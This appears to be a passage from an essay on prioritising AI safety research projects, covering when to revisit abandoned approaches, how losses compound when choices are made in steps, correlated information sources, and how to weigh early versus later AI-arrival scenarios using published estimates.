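A failed check doesn't prove the idea was bad. Steinhardt warns that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has often tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to do X. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who doesn't know whether an approach failed because it was wrong or because the whole problem is hard. The solver's best plan is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, going back would never make sense.

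An invented example shows why. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A month of work on a sound approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. After a failed month on the first approach, the chance that it is sound falls to 31%. If a second approach then fails, the chance that the *first* one is sound rises to 35%, and if a third fails, it rises to 38%. Each new failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, in which case a month of work usually fails even on a sound approach. So the researcher should keep her code and notes, including what she tried and for how long.

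### How the losses add up

Someone who follows the same steps but keeps only the winner at each one can lose most of the available value. In the six-option example, they start from a list without option E and then take the experts' first choice:

| Choice | Expected value | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all six (option E) | 24 | |
| Best on the list (advocacy) | 15 | 9 |
| Experts' first choice (evaluations) | 8 | 7 |

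The list keeps 62.5% of the value and the ranking keeps 53% of what is left, so the two together keep a third. Even mild losses compound, so four steps that each keep 80% of the value together keep only 41%.

Two questions can recover the losses. Asking the experts "What is missing from this list?" can recover up to 9 points if somebody suggests option E. Asking "What would each project achieve if AI comes soon, and what if it comes later?" can recover the other 7, because anyone can calculate from the answers that advocacy is worth 15 points and evaluations 8. The second question works only if the experts' figures are close to those in the table, which they may be if the experts based their ranking on something else, such as how rigorous the work looks.

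Asking only the first question may not raise the total. If the experts add option E to the list but only rank the projects, they will probably put an unfamiliar idea below evaluations, and the chooser still gets 8 points. Asking only the second question raises the total to 15, and asking both raises it to 24.

Ruling out projects that could do harm can also reduce how many points the questions recover. If the chooser has already removed advocacy because it could score −15, security is the best project left on the list, and asking for values by scenario recovers only 4 points. Recovering the other 3 depends on having a note of why the chooser removed advocacy and how likely the harm was.

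### When the steps share a source

A later step can sometimes catch the mistakes of an earlier one. For example, the experts might notice a gap in the list, and a measure such as published papers might reveal a bias in the experts. This will happen much less often if the list, the experts and the measure all rely on the same information.

For their 2025 survey of 53 experts, for example, O'Brien and colleagues took their research areas mainly from a 2024 overview of safety problems in language models and invited mainly people who had written papers illustrating those areas. If the overview missed an area, the survey could easily omit it too and have no respondents who worked on it. They reduced this problem by consulting about 15 experts on the list and by asking respondents what was missing. But a funder who takes projects from the overview and then checks them against the survey is relying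 on something close to a single source.

Expert judgments and proxies can also rely on the same evidence. In the six-option example, advocacy comes last both in the experts' ranking and in the count of published papers. If the experts know the five areas mainly through their papers, advocacy is last in both because campaigners don't publish papers, and the count doesn't independently confirm the experts' ranking.

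Suppose three lists each have a 30% chance of leaving out a particular good project. The chance that all three omit it is about 3% if the lists are independent, but still 30% if two were copied from the third. So the researcher wrote down where each of her ideas came from. If six of the eight had come from one review, she could have asked for ideas from someone who had never read it.

### Starting from a scenario instead

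Some people start with a picture of the future and work out their plans from it. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018) starts from four claims: alignment is hard, it largely determines whether advanced AI goes well, we will have less than two years' notice before such AI arrives, and extra effort should therefore go to plans that work if AI comes early. The essay recommends technical work over politics, and building services that researchers need. One commenter objected that most of these recommendations don't follow from the claims, a risk for anyone who plans this way.

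The argument for favouring early scenarios comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on its risks. Since returns diminish, each piece of work then matters more. He compares the value of work aimed at the two scenarios by multiplying three ratios:

**Early value / later value = (probability of early / probability of later) × (relevance of today's early-AI work / relevance of today's later-AI work) × (total work done by the later date / total work done by the early date)**

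"Early" meant within 20 years and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The deadline then makes no difference, and the third ratio compares the amount of work already done on each problem. With a median of 3 for that ratio, and leaving out relevance, the product is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours work on the later scenario. He thought the truth lay between the two models and suggested a mix of work on both scenarios.

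The estimates varied so widely that multiplying the lowest answers for the first model gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. The odds have also changed for anyone who now thinks early AI is more likely than not. The 0.6 and 0.4 from the six-option example give a first ratio of 1.5. If the other ratio were still 3, even the second model would give odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of early work.

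Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Mia's figures were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and Will's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Mia's are three to five times higher than Will's, but both contributors think the future would be better with 2035 than with 2027, by 29% and 54% respectively. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should therefore focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by about 30–50% more for that date than for 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably can, but that funders should focus nearer to 2035, since money takes time to spend well.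 Both contributors say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

The researcher can start immediately, so this argument favours early scenarios for her. However, she should not give them extra weight on top of her table. Her value for "soon" is meant to be marginal, so it should already allow for how little work others will have done by then, and extra weight would count the same advantage twice.

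Planning for one scenario can also hide good options. In the six-option example, someone who plans only for early AI picks advocacy even if they know about option E, and gives up 9 points of expected value. It is safer to use scenarios to think of projects and then judge every project in every scenario.

The commenter who criticised the 2018 essay's recommendations also pointed out that people need time to notice and adopt new work. Even someone who could write a recipe for safer AI within a month would need much longer to get developers to consider it. If the researcher begins in October 2026 and takes the full year, she will finish about two months before the end of 2027. Her detector will do little good in the earliest scenario unless a developer is already trying it by then, so she should look for a willing developer as soon as the four-week check succeeds.
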